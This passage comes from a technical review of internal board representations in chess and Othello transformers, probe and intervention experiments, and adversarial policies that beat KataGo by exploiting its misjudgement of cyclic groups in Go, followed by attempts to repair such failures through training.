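In the chess models, the decoded board and the model's output always differed significantly in how well they agreed with the rules. The gap was most striking for next-token models with a joint probe, where the decoded board always allowed the right moves but the model's own set of moves agreed much less well with both the rules and the decoded board.

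Part of this gap comes from the 0.01 threshold, a kind of threshold that Balogh and Jelasity criticised in Vafa and colleagues' tests. Here too, a next-token model trained on skilled games can score poorly when its internal board is perfect. So could a model that learned perfectly to spread its probability evenly over the legal options. If ten pieces can move, it gives each a probability of 0.1, so each move of a queen with 12 possible destinations gets 0.1/12, or about 0.008, which is below the threshold.

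### Gradients in the last layer

Two parts of each chess model read the last layer's activations: the probe, and the output head that produces the next-token probabilities. Each has a loss that measures its error. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which a small change to the activations would increase it fastest. If $g_B$ is the gradient of the probe's loss and $g_{NT}$ the gradient of the output head's, their cosine distance is

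$$d = 1-\frac{g_B\cdot g_{NT}}{\lVert g_B\rVert\,\lVert g_{NT}\rVert}$$

The distance is 0 when the gradients point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. Balogh and Jelasity found averages between 0.966 and 1.000 across the 24 models. They conclude that the probe and the output head rely on independent parts of the activations.

Nearly perpendicular gradients are normal in a space with many dimensions. The activation vectors have 768 entries, and two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√768, or ±0.036. The largest average cosine in the experiment was 0.034.

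Training on random games is another reason to expect a large distance in next-token models. The output head's loss depends on which legal move was played, and a better board cannot help predict a random choice among legal moves, so much of the gradient from that loss is noise. This reason doesn't apply to models trained to spread their probability over the legal moves.

The choice of layer is a more serious problem. In a GPT-2 model, only the output head reads the last layer's activations, and it rescales the vector and computes one weighted sum per token. But the legality of a move depends on combinations of squares, as when a rook needs every square along its path to be empty. A weighted sum cannot compute that in general, so earlier layers must do most of the computation. The last layer's residual stream may still contain the board after earlier layers have used it. The gradients would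 then be almost perpendicular even in a model that derives every move from its board.

Research on other networks also suggests caution about using angles to infer what a network relies on. *MetaOthello* compared the directions that probes found for different rule variants. Even when two variants' directions were only moderately similar, edits along one variant's directions could steer the network on the other variant's boards about as well as edits along the other variant's own directions. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a probe that labels statements as true or false from a language model's activations. They found that the geometry of the probe's weights could not identify which features the model used, and that identifying them required interventions.

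### Deleting a piece from a chess model's board

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) did intervene on chess models. He trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games, the same collection that Balogh and Jelasity later used. The models read games in standard chess notation, one character at a time, and predict the next character.

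Karvonen trained linear probes on every layer, with labels relative to the player about to move. The best probes labelled 99.1% of squares correctly on the smaller model and 99.6% on the larger one, compared with about 75% on untrained networks. The F1 score was at least 0.97 for every type of piece, so empty squares do not explain the accuracy. On next-token models trained on this collection, Balogh and Jelasity's separately trained probe made three to eight times as many errors as Karvonen's, although they describe their probes as comparable. They read only the last layer and labelled pieces as black or white, which is harder for a linear probe to learn.

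The intervention has four steps:

1. Give the model the start of a game and find the piece that it most wants to move, such as a white pawn on c2.
2. Take the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" and subtract a multiple of it from the activations: $x' = x-\alpha\,p_{\text{pawn, c2}}$.
3. Leave the move list unchanged and sample five moves from the edited model.
4. Check whether each move is legal on a board without the pawn.

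Deleting the piece the model would otherwise move makes the test harder. Karvonen explains in his blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* that deleting a random piece would leave most of the original legal moves legal.

The table shows the share of sampled moves that were legal on each board, from 5,000 positions:

| Model | Legal on the original board | Legal without the piece |
|---|---|---|
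| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The rise from 41% to 90% might only mean that the edit discouraged the model from moving that pawn, so the drop in the other column is better evidence. At least 8.6% of the edited 8-layer model's moves (90.4% minus 81.8%) were legal only if the pawn was gone, such as moving the queen to the pawn's square. Without the edit, no more than 0.2% could have been moves of this kind. The edit therefore also changed how the model moved its other pieces, as expected if the model derives its moves from the board.

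The edit was imprecise. Removing the c2 pawn also made the decoded positions of the other pawns less distinct, and about one move in ten was still illegal on the new board. When Karvonen searched for the best value of α for each move, he got legal moves about 98% of the time. This figure is an upper bound because he could keep trying values until one worked.

He also found that poor play in unfamiliar positions can have causes other than a wrong internal board. After 20 random opening moves, the larger model's score against a weak setting of the chess engine Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7%, counting draws as half a win. A probe for player strength classified 99.4% of these games as played by weak players, which suggests that the model was imitating weak play. Adding a "high skill" direction to the activations raised the score to 43.2%. The test measured the strength of the moves, not their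 legality, so it doesn't explain the illegal moves in adversarial games.

### The two chess results and the choice of layer

Karvonen also edited one layer at a time in the 8-layer model. The success rate is the share of moves that were legal on the edited board, for which the figure without an edit is 41.0%:

| Edited layer | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
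| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

Editing the fifth layer worked nearly as well as editing several layers, while editing the last layer had almost no effect. A study of only this model's last layer would have found an accurate board with little influence on its moves, although the model had used the board in its middle layers. Karvonen's results therefore don't conflict with the gradient results, because an unused board in the last layer is only weak evidence about whether earlier layers used it.

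Othello models show the same pattern. Hazineh and colleagues' edits to the last two layers had no visible effect. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin replaced the network's whole activation vector at the current move, after one layer, with a vector computed only from the desired board. In about 28,000 tests, this worked best after layers 4 and 5, although the probe was most accurate at layer 6. Later layers must therefore be able to derive moves from a board. They could still get information from earlier moves through attention, which probably pulled the predictions back towards the original game.

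*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found something similar in image networks that count objects. Probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the last layer that correspond to the objects, but replacing those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the corresponding activations could change the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

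The choice of layer does not explain all of Balogh and Jelasity's evidence. An error in the board in a model's middle layers would probably remain in the last layer, so their comparison of illegal moves with the decoded board is still relevant. They also attacked their models with unusual games, while Karvonen edited positions from games like those in training. His model might rely on its board in ordinary positions and on shortcuts in stranger ones. Nanda and colleagues saw hints of this in Othello, where the network may have several ways of finding legal moves late in the game. Nobody appears to have repeated Karvonen's edits on Balogh and Jelasity's models.

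### The missing measurement

Balogh and Jelasity report the accuracy of their probes on ordinary games and on games against the board-state oracle. They do not report it for games won by the illegal-move oracle, their strongest attack, and no one else appears to have measured it. If the decoded board in those positions had errors that made the model's illegal moves legal, those errors would probably explain the moves. If the decoded board were correct, the fault would more likely lie in applying the rules or in not using the board.

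*Physics of Language Models* (2024) made a measurement of this kind for school mathematics. The researchers trained a language model on computer-generated word problems, so a program could determine which quantities were needed and which were ready to calculate. They applied probes at the first wrong step of each wrong solution. Most errors occurred where the model's internal state wrongly marked a quantity as needed or as ready. The chess equivalent would be an internal board that is wrong when the model makes an illegal move.

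Even if a probe decoded the correct board every time the network failed, this would not prove that the network's output ignores the board. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, in which a model always scores option A highest, but its score for option B reveals the right answer exactly. A probe on the activations would be correct whenever the model was wrong, even though the information also reached the model's scores and only the final choice failed.

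### Whether the mistakes fit one wrong world

Mistakes can also be informative without a probe. If a network has a single wrong board, all its errors on that position should fit that board. For example, an Othello network that failed to flip D5 after C5 should predict the illegal moves B5, D3 and F5 and leave out the legal move C6. If it predicted the illegal moves but also gave C6 a high probability, that one wrong board could not explain its output.

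Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, applied this idea to GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model. The model made the same mistakes when they rephrased a prompt or translated it into another language. But its answers were often inconsistent when they used substantially different prompts that relied on the same information. They suggest that the model's answers may not come from one universal world model.

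This doesn't settle the matter for the chess models, because GPT-4o answers questions in natural language and may use different methods for different kinds of question. But the test can also be applied to games. Researchers could take a position in which a model fails, reach it by several move orders, and check whether one wrong board explains both the illegal moves and the missing legal moves in each case. They would have to limit how much that board may differ from the true one, since with enough wrong squares some board will fit almost any set of errors.

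### An experiment that could separate the explanations

An experiment on Balogh and Jelasity's chess models could proceed as follows:

1. Run the illegal-move oracle and keep the positions in which the model replies with an illegal move before move 150. Set false endings aside.
2. Match each failure with a position in which the model replies legally, from the same stage of an adversarial game and with a similar number of pieces.
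3. Train probes on every layer, with "mine" and "yours" labels and extra outputs for castling rights and *en passant*. Use ordinary games for training, because a probe trained on the failures might learn to correct the model's errors instead of reading them.
4. Edit boards in ordinary positions to find the layers where edits change the model's moves most reliably.
5. Decode the board from those layers at each failure. Check how often the chosen illegal move is legal on the decoded board, and how often other illegal moves are.
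6. If the decoded board is wrong, edit it to match the true one and see whether the illegal move disappears.
7. If the decoded board is right, delete the piece that the model tried to move, or change another square that affects the legal moves. See whether the model's predictions change as the rules require.

If the correction in step 6 removes most of the illegal moves, the main fault is a wrong board. If the decoded board is right and the predictions follow the edits in step 7, the model uses its board but misapplies a rule. If the predictions follow the edits in the matched positions but not in the failures, the model probably stops relying on its board when it fails. Without the matched positions, a failed edit could just mean that the editing method doesn't work in adversarial games.

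The edits also need controls. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), which reports edits of this kind in Othello, checks that each target board is legal and that its legal moves differ from those of the original board. Researchers should also decode the board again after each edit. In one of Baldwin's examples, an edit to the disc on A1 also flipped the disc on B2. The network's predictions were wrong for the board he intended but right for the board his edit produced.

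Comparing edits to the internal board with random edits of the same size would show whether any disturbance has a similar effect. These board edits should also change only the directions that encode the board. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) instead copied a language model's complete activation vector from one board position to another. At layer 25 of 28, this switched the model's answer to the best move for the other board in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 12 when the vector came from an unrelated board. But a vector from such a late layer may already contain the chosen move, so copying it could transfer the move without showing that the model derived it from a board.

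Chess adds a complication because the model chooses a starting square and then a destination. Balogh and Jelasity applied their probes only after complete moves, when the model is about to choose the next starting square. To study a wrong destination, such as one that takes a bishop through another piece, researchers would also have to decode and edit the board after the model has chosen the starting square.

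Othello avoids this complication and offers another way to find misapplied rules. *From States to Dynamics* trained probes on Othello-GPT to read the board and others to label the move just played as legal or illegal. On test sequences that differed only in the last move, the legality probe was right 89% of the time. If the board probe was right about a position but the legality probe labeled an illegal move there as legal, that would suggest an error in applying the rules. However, the legality probe labels a move after it has been played, and the network may use a different computation to choose its own moves.

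## Adversarial policies against Go programs

Go programs receive the true board, so they can only misjudge what they infer from it, such as whether a group of stones will survive. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found such an error in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent that nearly always beats KataGo by capturing one large group, but loses to novices.

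### Groups, liberties and eyes

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19×19. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, and then removes its stones. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board, counting both stones and the empty points they surround, wins.

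The following position on a 7×7 board is artificial, but it contains everything the attack needs:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | W | W | W | W | W | W | W |
| **6** | W | B | B | B | B | B | W |
| **5** | W | B | W | W | W | B | W |
| **4** | · | B | W | · | W | B | W |
| **3** | W | B | W | W | W | B | W |
| **2** | W | B | B | B | B | B | W |
| **1** | W | W | W | W | W | W | W |

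Black's 16 stones form a *cyclic group*, a group that makes a closed loop around other stones. Its only liberty is A4. If it is White's turn, White can capture all 16 stones by playing on A4. If it is Black's turn, Black can save the group by playing on A4, which captures the 23 white stones outside the loop, or on D4, which captures the eight inside.

D4 is an *eye* of the inner white group, an empty point that the group encloses. The opponent can capture a group with only one eye by filling that eye when it is the group's last liberty. A second eye prevents this, because a stone played in either eye would have no liberties while the other stayed open. Players call a group *alive* if the opponent can't capture it against good defence, and *dead* if its owner can't save it.

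Whether a group is alive depends on how play could continue, so no input to the program states it.

### How an adversarial policy learns

In the chess attacks, an illegal reply proved that the network had made an error. A Go program's software blocks illegal moves, so an attack succeeds only if the adversary wins the game, and its success rate is the adversary's win rate.

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method with simulated humanoid robots that compete against each other. Researchers could already make such a system fail by tampering with its observations, but an attacker usually can't do that. Gleave and colleagues instead trained an opponent whose own movements caused the failure. This opponent won reliably with movements that looked random and uncoordinated. The victims were below human level, which left open whether a much stronger player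 would also be vulnerable.

KataGo is far stronger than any human. Its network mainly outputs a *policy*, which gives a probability for each next move, and a *value*, which estimates the chance of winning. KataGo improves on both with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before a move. KataGo learned by playing against itself, training its policy to match the search results and its value to predict the winner.

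Wang and colleagues replaced self-play with what they call victim-play. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and trains only on positions where it is to move, so it learns to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights.

The adversary's search also has to predict KataGo's replies. At its own turns, it explores the move c from position x that maximises

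$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\hat\pi(c\mid x)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

The first term is the average value, for the adversary, of the positions already searched after c. The second favours moves to which the adversary's own policy π̂ gives a high probability and which it has searched little so far. S counts the positions searched below a point in the tree, and α sets the balance between the two terms. At KataGo's turns, the search does not look for KataGo's best move. It draws a move from KataGo's own policy:

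$$c \sim \pi^{\text{victim}}(\cdot\mid x)$$

The adversary's search pursues a trap that KataGo could easily escape if KataGo's policy is unlikely to choose the escape. An ordinary search would reject the same trap because it assumes that the opponent will find a good defence.

The adversary's model of KataGo is exact only when KataGo plays without search. A second version of the method runs a full search for KataGo at each of its turns in the tree, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits in each simulated search. With 600 visits for the adversary and 100 for each simulated reply, one move takes about 60,000 visits.

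The adversary started with random weights, so it would have lost every game to a strong opponent and learned little about winning. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against an early version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Once it could beat the latest version playing without search, they repeatedly doubled KataGo's visits, up to 131,072 per move. The adversary played about a million games in total. It could learn to prepare a capture over a hundred moves or more, whereas the search used on chess models looked only one reply ahead and learned nothing between games.

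### An earlier attack through passing

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, though many Go players would not count these as wins. The adversary took one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead. Human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them. The computer rules used in these games left most such stones on the board, and KataGo got no points for the territory around them.

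Wang and colleagues address the objection that the attack exploited a scoring rule. They reply that KataGo had trained under these rules, was set to use them, and had its options for human-style play switched off. After its last move, KataGo predicted a win by about 135 points on average, when it was one move from losing by about 86. This answers the charge that the program was misconfigured, but the attack reveals an error about when to pass and is weak evidence of whether KataGo can tell living groups from dead ones. The attack also stopped working once KataGo searched as few as 32 positions per move.

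Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. They repeated the training against it, and the new adversary found the cyclic attack.

### Win rates and the effect of search

The new adversary also beat the original KataGo, without the passing rule. It used 600 visits per move in each of these matches:

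| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this version of KataGo plays at the level of a weak professional without search and surpasses the best humans at around 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary's win rate at that setting is uncertain because it comes from only 50 games. The 95% interval is roughly 58% to 83%, though even 58% would be remarkable against such a strong opponent.

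Training the adversary took 2,223 days of computation on a V100 graphics processor, at most 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and the passing rule.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to novices. Its wins therefore suggest that KataGo has a blind spot. The win rate alone would not prove this, because a better player would also win. Wang and colleagues tested the adversary on a public Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. One of the researchers, a novice, also beat it.

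Search can make up for a wrong evaluation if it reaches the capture, because the board then clearly shows the loss. To test this, an expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost with about 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. At 500,000 visits, KataGo ranked a winning move first in eight of the ten positions.

The adversary adapted to KataGo's use of more search. In a sample of games against KataGo at the lower search setting, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. When the fully trained adversary played against KataGo with ten million visits, the gap was 8.4 moves, so KataGo had to search further ahead to detect the threat. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

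### A cyclic game

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the attack in three stages: the adversary builds a small group, KataGo's stones surround it, and the adversary surrounds those stones. Wang and colleagues follow one such game in detail, with the adversary playing White and KataGo playing Black with 1,600 visits per move.

White's first moves are poor, and before move 10 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%. At move 20, White starts a group of four stones in one quarter of the board that is dead by normal standards. Elsewhere, White plays close to the edges and leaves the centre to Black. The team suspects that this helps later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it can leave White's moves there unanswered.

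From move 74, White builds a trap around its apparently dead stones. Black's stones already enclose them, and over more than a hundred moves White slowly encloses Black's stones in turn. Black's group becomes a loop with White both inside and outside, as in the 7×7 position. Until move 189, Black has simple ways to save the group, which the team thinks even someone who had played for a few months might find, but Black plays elsewhere. White's move 189 closes the last escape, and the game continues for another 109 moves with Black's position already lost.

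In most games of this kind, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often just one move before the capture. The adversary's estimate changes much more gradually. In one game, KataGo's estimate swung up and down between moves 248 and 272 before consistently predicting a loss.

KataGo's occasional wins are not good evidence that it detected the trap. In four of the ten games the team examined, the adversary missed a chance to capture the ring. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but mostly with moves it could equally have played just to tidy up a won game.

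### Other programs and a human player

Without further training, the adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Its search still modeled its opponent as KataGo, so it kept predicting the wrong replies.

These low rates need not mean that the two programs judge cyclic groups better. One of KataGo's early, weak versions resisted the late attacks better than its strong successors. The team's expert concluded that the early version did not detect the trap either. It made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, and some of them happened to save the group. A program's style therefore affects how often the attack succeeds, regardless of how well the program judges the group. David Wu, who created KataGo, tested cyclic positions by hand on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and found that all three misjudged them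 as badly as KataGo did.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and played it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a public server, a customised KataGo run by other people. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat practically any opponent. He used the same attack to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since repeated the attack on several programs.

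Pelrine's wins show that the fault covers a whole class of positions that people can recognise, which the adversary's win rate alone could not establish. The adversary might have found particular arrangements of stones that happen to disturb one network, as tiny changes to a photograph can fool an image classifier, but a person could not reproduce such a fragile effect in new games against different programs.

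### Changing one stone

To test whether the loop itself causes the misjudgement, Wang and colleagues took a position from one of the human games and changed the colour of a single stone, which breaks the loop. The change affects the score by at most one point and does not alter any group's liberties, whether any group lives or dies, or the best next moves. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the two positions very differently.

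This result is the most informative about the cause. If KataGo had a general difficulty with large groups, or with groups under attack from both sides, it should misjudge both positions. Wu made similar edits, keeping the inner group surrounded but arranging the surrounding stones so that they did not link back to each other, and the misjudgement again disappeared. This also counts against the simple explanation that KataGo has learned to treat any group that encloses an apparently dead one as safe.

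Wang and colleagues then looked for the difference in the network's activations. Each layer of KataGo's network has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board between the cyclic position and the broken one, while earlier layers had no comparable difference. The same channels differed when the researchers gave one cyclic position to both the original KataGo and a later version trained partly on such positions. They also differed, but less strongly, between two positions where the cyclic group was actually alive. In a control pair where the ring was already broken, an irrelevant change to one stone did not affect them.

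What these channels represent is less clear. A record of one group's safety would probably differ mainly where that group stands, but these channels differ everywhere, and their sign depends on whose turn it is. They may therefore carry an overall judgement, such as who is winning, that changes because an earlier layer has already misjudged the group. The fainter difference for the living group would fit this reading, since a bias towards rating the group safe would not distort the overall judgement when the group really is safe. Wang and colleagues caution that the problem may not start at layer 26. The original and retrained versions already diverge noticeably from about layer 16, and more strongly at layers 21 and 22. The study covers only three cyclic positions and one control, and it compares activations without editing them.

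### Counting around a ring

Wang and colleagues report Wu's explanation that the network cannot detect when information travelling around the ring has returned to its starting point. The network then counts the same liberties several times and rates the group as very safe.

KataGo's network is convolutional, which means that each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. (It also has some components that summarise the whole board.) No stone can see its whole group at once, so Wu suggests that stones pass partial counts along the group, layer by layer. In a simplified version, let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone i, and let $r_i^{(k)}$ be the count that has reached stone i from its left after k layers. It starts at zero, and then

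$$r_i^{(k)} = r_{i-1}^{(k-1)} + \ell_{i-1}$$

In a straight row of stones, the first stone receives no count from its left, so each stone's count from the left stops growing once it includes every stone on that side. Adding the count from the right and the stone's own liberties gives the correct total. The same method works for a branching group with no loops.

A ring has no first stone, so the counts keep growing. Suppose a ring of 20 stones has two liberties left. After 40 layers, the counts have gone round twice in each direction, and every stone has received four liberties from each side. A group that White could capture in two moves then appears to have at least eight liberties.

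Such a total is a proxy state in the sense used for Othello, because it matches the true count for nearly every group that occurs in play. Small rings around a single eye are common, but a few layers can recognise these compact rings as a shape. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. Training therefore does little to replace a method that needs little computation with one that also handles loops. He was more than 70% confident that the combination of a convolutional network and very few examples was the main reason for the weakness.

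Two facts make a literal miscount of liberties less likely. Earlier Go networks had miscounted the liberties of very large groups, so KataGo's developers used ordinary code to compute liberty counts and gave them to the network as an input. KataGo could still produce a wrong count, but only by failing to use the correct one in its input. Wang and colleagues also saw KataGo misjudge groups in which one stone of the ring was missing. A count that followed only touching stones would stop at the gap. KataGo may treat stones as connected when they can still be joined, as human players do.

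Wu suspects that the network may miscount eyes as well as liberties, and he recommends looking at eyes first. Strong players care less about the number of liberties than about how many moves a capture would really take, which depends on the surrounding fight. But in training games, a group with two or more eyes is almost always alive, whatever surrounds it. If the network counted part of an eye again on each trip around the ring, it would evaluate the group as having two eyes and therefore as safe from capture. This would explain the 99% confidence better than overcounted liberties would.

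### A transformer with the same weakness

If convolution were essential to the fault, a network without it should judge cyclic groups correctly. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* with a vision transformer, whose attention can combine information from distant parts of the board within one layer. They trained it from scratch through self-play. They estimated that it reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

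The transformer had the same weakness. After further training against it, the cyclic adversary won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits. The original adversary, trained only on KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause, and they name self-play as a likely remaining candidate. A program that plays only against itself may never try the moves that would expose its error. The result rules out the simplest version of Wu's explanation, that convolution alone causes the fault. Wu had said beforehand that he did not know whether a transformer would do better.

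The rest of his explanation could still be correct. A transformer that adds up evidence from connected stones can also count some of it twice, and its self-play games presumably also contain few large rings. The two accounts are compatible, since self-play may be the reason large rings are so rare in the data. The experiment shows that two different architectures misjudge the same kind of position, but not that they use the same computation to do so.

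### How far this supports a faulty proxy for group life

There is strong behavioural evidence that KataGo relies on a proxy. Its evaluation of a group changes depending on whether the group closes into a loop, even though this made no difference to the group's fate in the positions tested. KataGo consistently overestimates the group's safety, and independently trained programs make the same error.

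Cyclic groups may be only the most exploitable case of a wider weakness. About two-fifths of the way through its training, the adversary could beat KataGo without search by capturing large groups with few liberties, most of which were not cyclic. It settled on cyclic groups later, and only then learned to beat KataGo with search. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested whether a language-based Go model could tell if a move leaves a group with exactly one liberty (atari). The model was less accurate for larger groups. When a small change to the position meant that the same move no longer gave atari, the model classified both versions correctly in only 14.6% of pairs. This suggests that more than one kind of network has trouble following large groups, but it doesn't show how KataGo follows them.

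No one has proved what the proxy consists of. It could be a count of liberties, a count of eyes or a looser estimate of strength. None of the studies described here traced such a count through KataGo's layers the way the 2024 group traced neuron 421 in Othello-GPT.

KataGo has an output that would help. Besides its policy and value, the network predicts which player will end up owning each point. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) used these predictions to map territory and compared them with Leela Zero's estimates. The two programs broadly agreed on which groups were alive, even where their maps differed most. Agreement about cyclic groups would prove little, though, because both programs have the weakness.

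A more direct test would use the pairs of positions that differ by one stone. If KataGo's ownership predictions assigned the doomed ring to its owner in the cyclic position and to the opponent in the broken one, the error would clearly be about whether the group is alive and not, for instance, about which move to play. Researchers could then copy activations from the broken position into the cyclic one, a few channels in one layer at a time, and check whether the ownership prediction, the estimated chance of winning and the chosen move all change. The earliest layer where a small edit corrects all three would be the best place to look for the faulty count.

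## What training repairs and what it leaves

Developers can try to repair a network by changing its training, without first finding the fault inside it. Balogh and Jelasity varied their chess models' training data and objective, and KataGo's developers added cyclic positions to its self-play. These changes often made failures rarer in ordinary games or stopped a known attack, but after each change, the next search still found failures.

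### More games

The simplest repair is more data. The table shows how three of Balogh and Jelasity's next-token models, all trained on random games, performed in ordinary games and against the illegal-move oracle, the attack that looks one reply ahead for a likely illegal move:

| Training games | Illegal moves in ordinary games | Oracle's success rate | Successes through an illegal move | Average length under attack |
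|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 3.66% | 99.6% | 84.2% | 20.9 moves |
| 2 million | 0.86% | 99.9% | 69.5% | 27.9 moves |
| 10 million | 0.14% | 97.2% | 44.5% | 51.5 moves |

The lengths count both players' moves after the warm-up sequence, so the first model made about 10 replies per game and the third about 26. With 20 times as much data, illegal moves became 26 times rarer in ordinary games, but the model lasted only two and a half times as long under attack.

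The oracle forced an illegal move about half as often from the third model as from the first. But false endings rose from 15.3% of games to 50.2%, which offset most of that gain in the total. Some of the games that ended this way might have produced an illegal move if they had continued.

### Random games and expert games

Vafa and colleagues found that an Othello network trained on random games passed their tests, but one trained on championship games did not. The chess models at first seem to show the opposite. From familiar openings, the oracle beat the next-token model trained on 16 million human games about 38.5% of the time, compared with 97.2% for the model trained on 10 million random games.

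Balogh and Jelasity argue that this apparent soundness is misleading. A model trained on skilled games learns to predict good moves as well as legal ones, so it gives high probability to only a few moves in each position. They suggest that its play therefore stays close to the games it knows. To test this, they replaced the warm-up sequences with random legal moves that did not occur in the training set. The table gives the results for the model trained on human games and for a second model trained on the same games together with a board probe:

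| Warm-up sequence | Oracle | Oracle, with joint probe | Random moves | Random moves, with joint probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from training games | about 38.5% | about 35% | 10.7% | 7.5% |
| 20 random moves | 66.7% | 65.9% | 24.4% | 22.1% |
| 40 random moves | 78.5% | 73.5% | 36.0% | 27.2% |
| 60 random moves | 86.4% | 79.7% | 49.5% | 34.3% |

The model clearly depends on familiar play, but the random warm-ups were also longer than the familiar ones. After 60 moves, a game is at a different stage and closer to move 150, where many of the models collapse. A fairer comparison would start from positions 60 moves into human games. Length alone probably doesn't explain the first jump, from about 38.5% to 66.7%, because those warm-ups differ by only ten moves.

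Strong play may also protect the model by ending games sooner, which gives it fewer chances to break a rule. Its games against random moves lasted only about 50 moves after the familiar warm-up, and nearly 90% of them ended without a failure, most likely because the model checkmated its opponent. Random openings may remove some of this protection by leaving the model in a worse position.

The model trained on human games may still have learned something that the model trained on random games did not. It failed against the oracle 66.7% of the time after 20 random moves, while the other model failed 97.2% of the time after ten moves taken from its own training data. Quick wins could also explain some of that gap, but Balogh and Jelasity do not report how long the games from random openings lasted.

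### Training on every legal move

Next-token training gives a model no way to tell an illegal move from a legal one that strong players never make. Balogh and Jelasity's alternative objective uses a chess program to list all the legal options. The target for the first token of a move gives equal probability to every square that holds a movable piece, and the target for the second gives equal probability to every square that the chosen piece can reach.

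On 10 million random games, the new objective changed the results against the oracle as follows:

| | Next-token training | Training on all legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's success rate | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| Through an illegal move | 44.5% | 50.7% |
| Through a false ending | 50.2% | 33.1% |
| Neither | 2.5% | 15.4% |
| Average length | 51.5 moves | 81.4 moves |

The model lasted more than 50% longer, but it still failed in nearly every game. More games also went past move 150. If the unclassified failures mostly happen after that point, as the published averages suggest, then failures before it fell from 94.7% of games to 83.8%. The final failure rate doesn't show this modest improvement, which came entirely from fewer false endings. The improvement also depends on the amount of data. With 500,000 random games, the new objective slightly shortened games against the oracle, from 20.9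 moves to 18.7.

Balogh and Jelasity treat longer games as a sign of resilience. This is reasonable for the oracle, which wins almost every game, because a game's length is then the time until the model fails. Length is a less reliable sign for weak attacks, since many of those games end legally. When the adversary played the model's own preferred moves, average length rose from 46.7 to 125.5 moves under the new objective, but the longer games gave the model more time to fail, and the failure rate rose from 17.2% to 90.0%.

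With human games, the new objective reduced illegal moves in ordinary games from 0.15% to 0.02%, the lowest rate of any of the 24 models, but the model's failure rate against random moves rose from 10.7% to 91.4% of games. Illegal moves and false endings explain only 16.7 percentage points of the new failure rate. The model had learned to treat all legal moves alike, so it presumably no longer played for checkmate, and its games lasted an average of 132 moves after the warm-up.

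The objective repaired one fault, the false endings that the next-token model had learned from resigned games. Against the model's own preferred moves, false endings fell from 21.2% of games to 2.4%, but illegal moves rose from 3.0% to 34.1%.

### Training the board probe with the model

A more direct repair is to reward the network for representing the board, as Balogh and Jelasity did with their joint probes. The probes made the decoded board almost perfect but did not make the next-token model trained on 10 million random games any harder for the oracle to beat. The average game was slightly shorter, at 50.1 moves.

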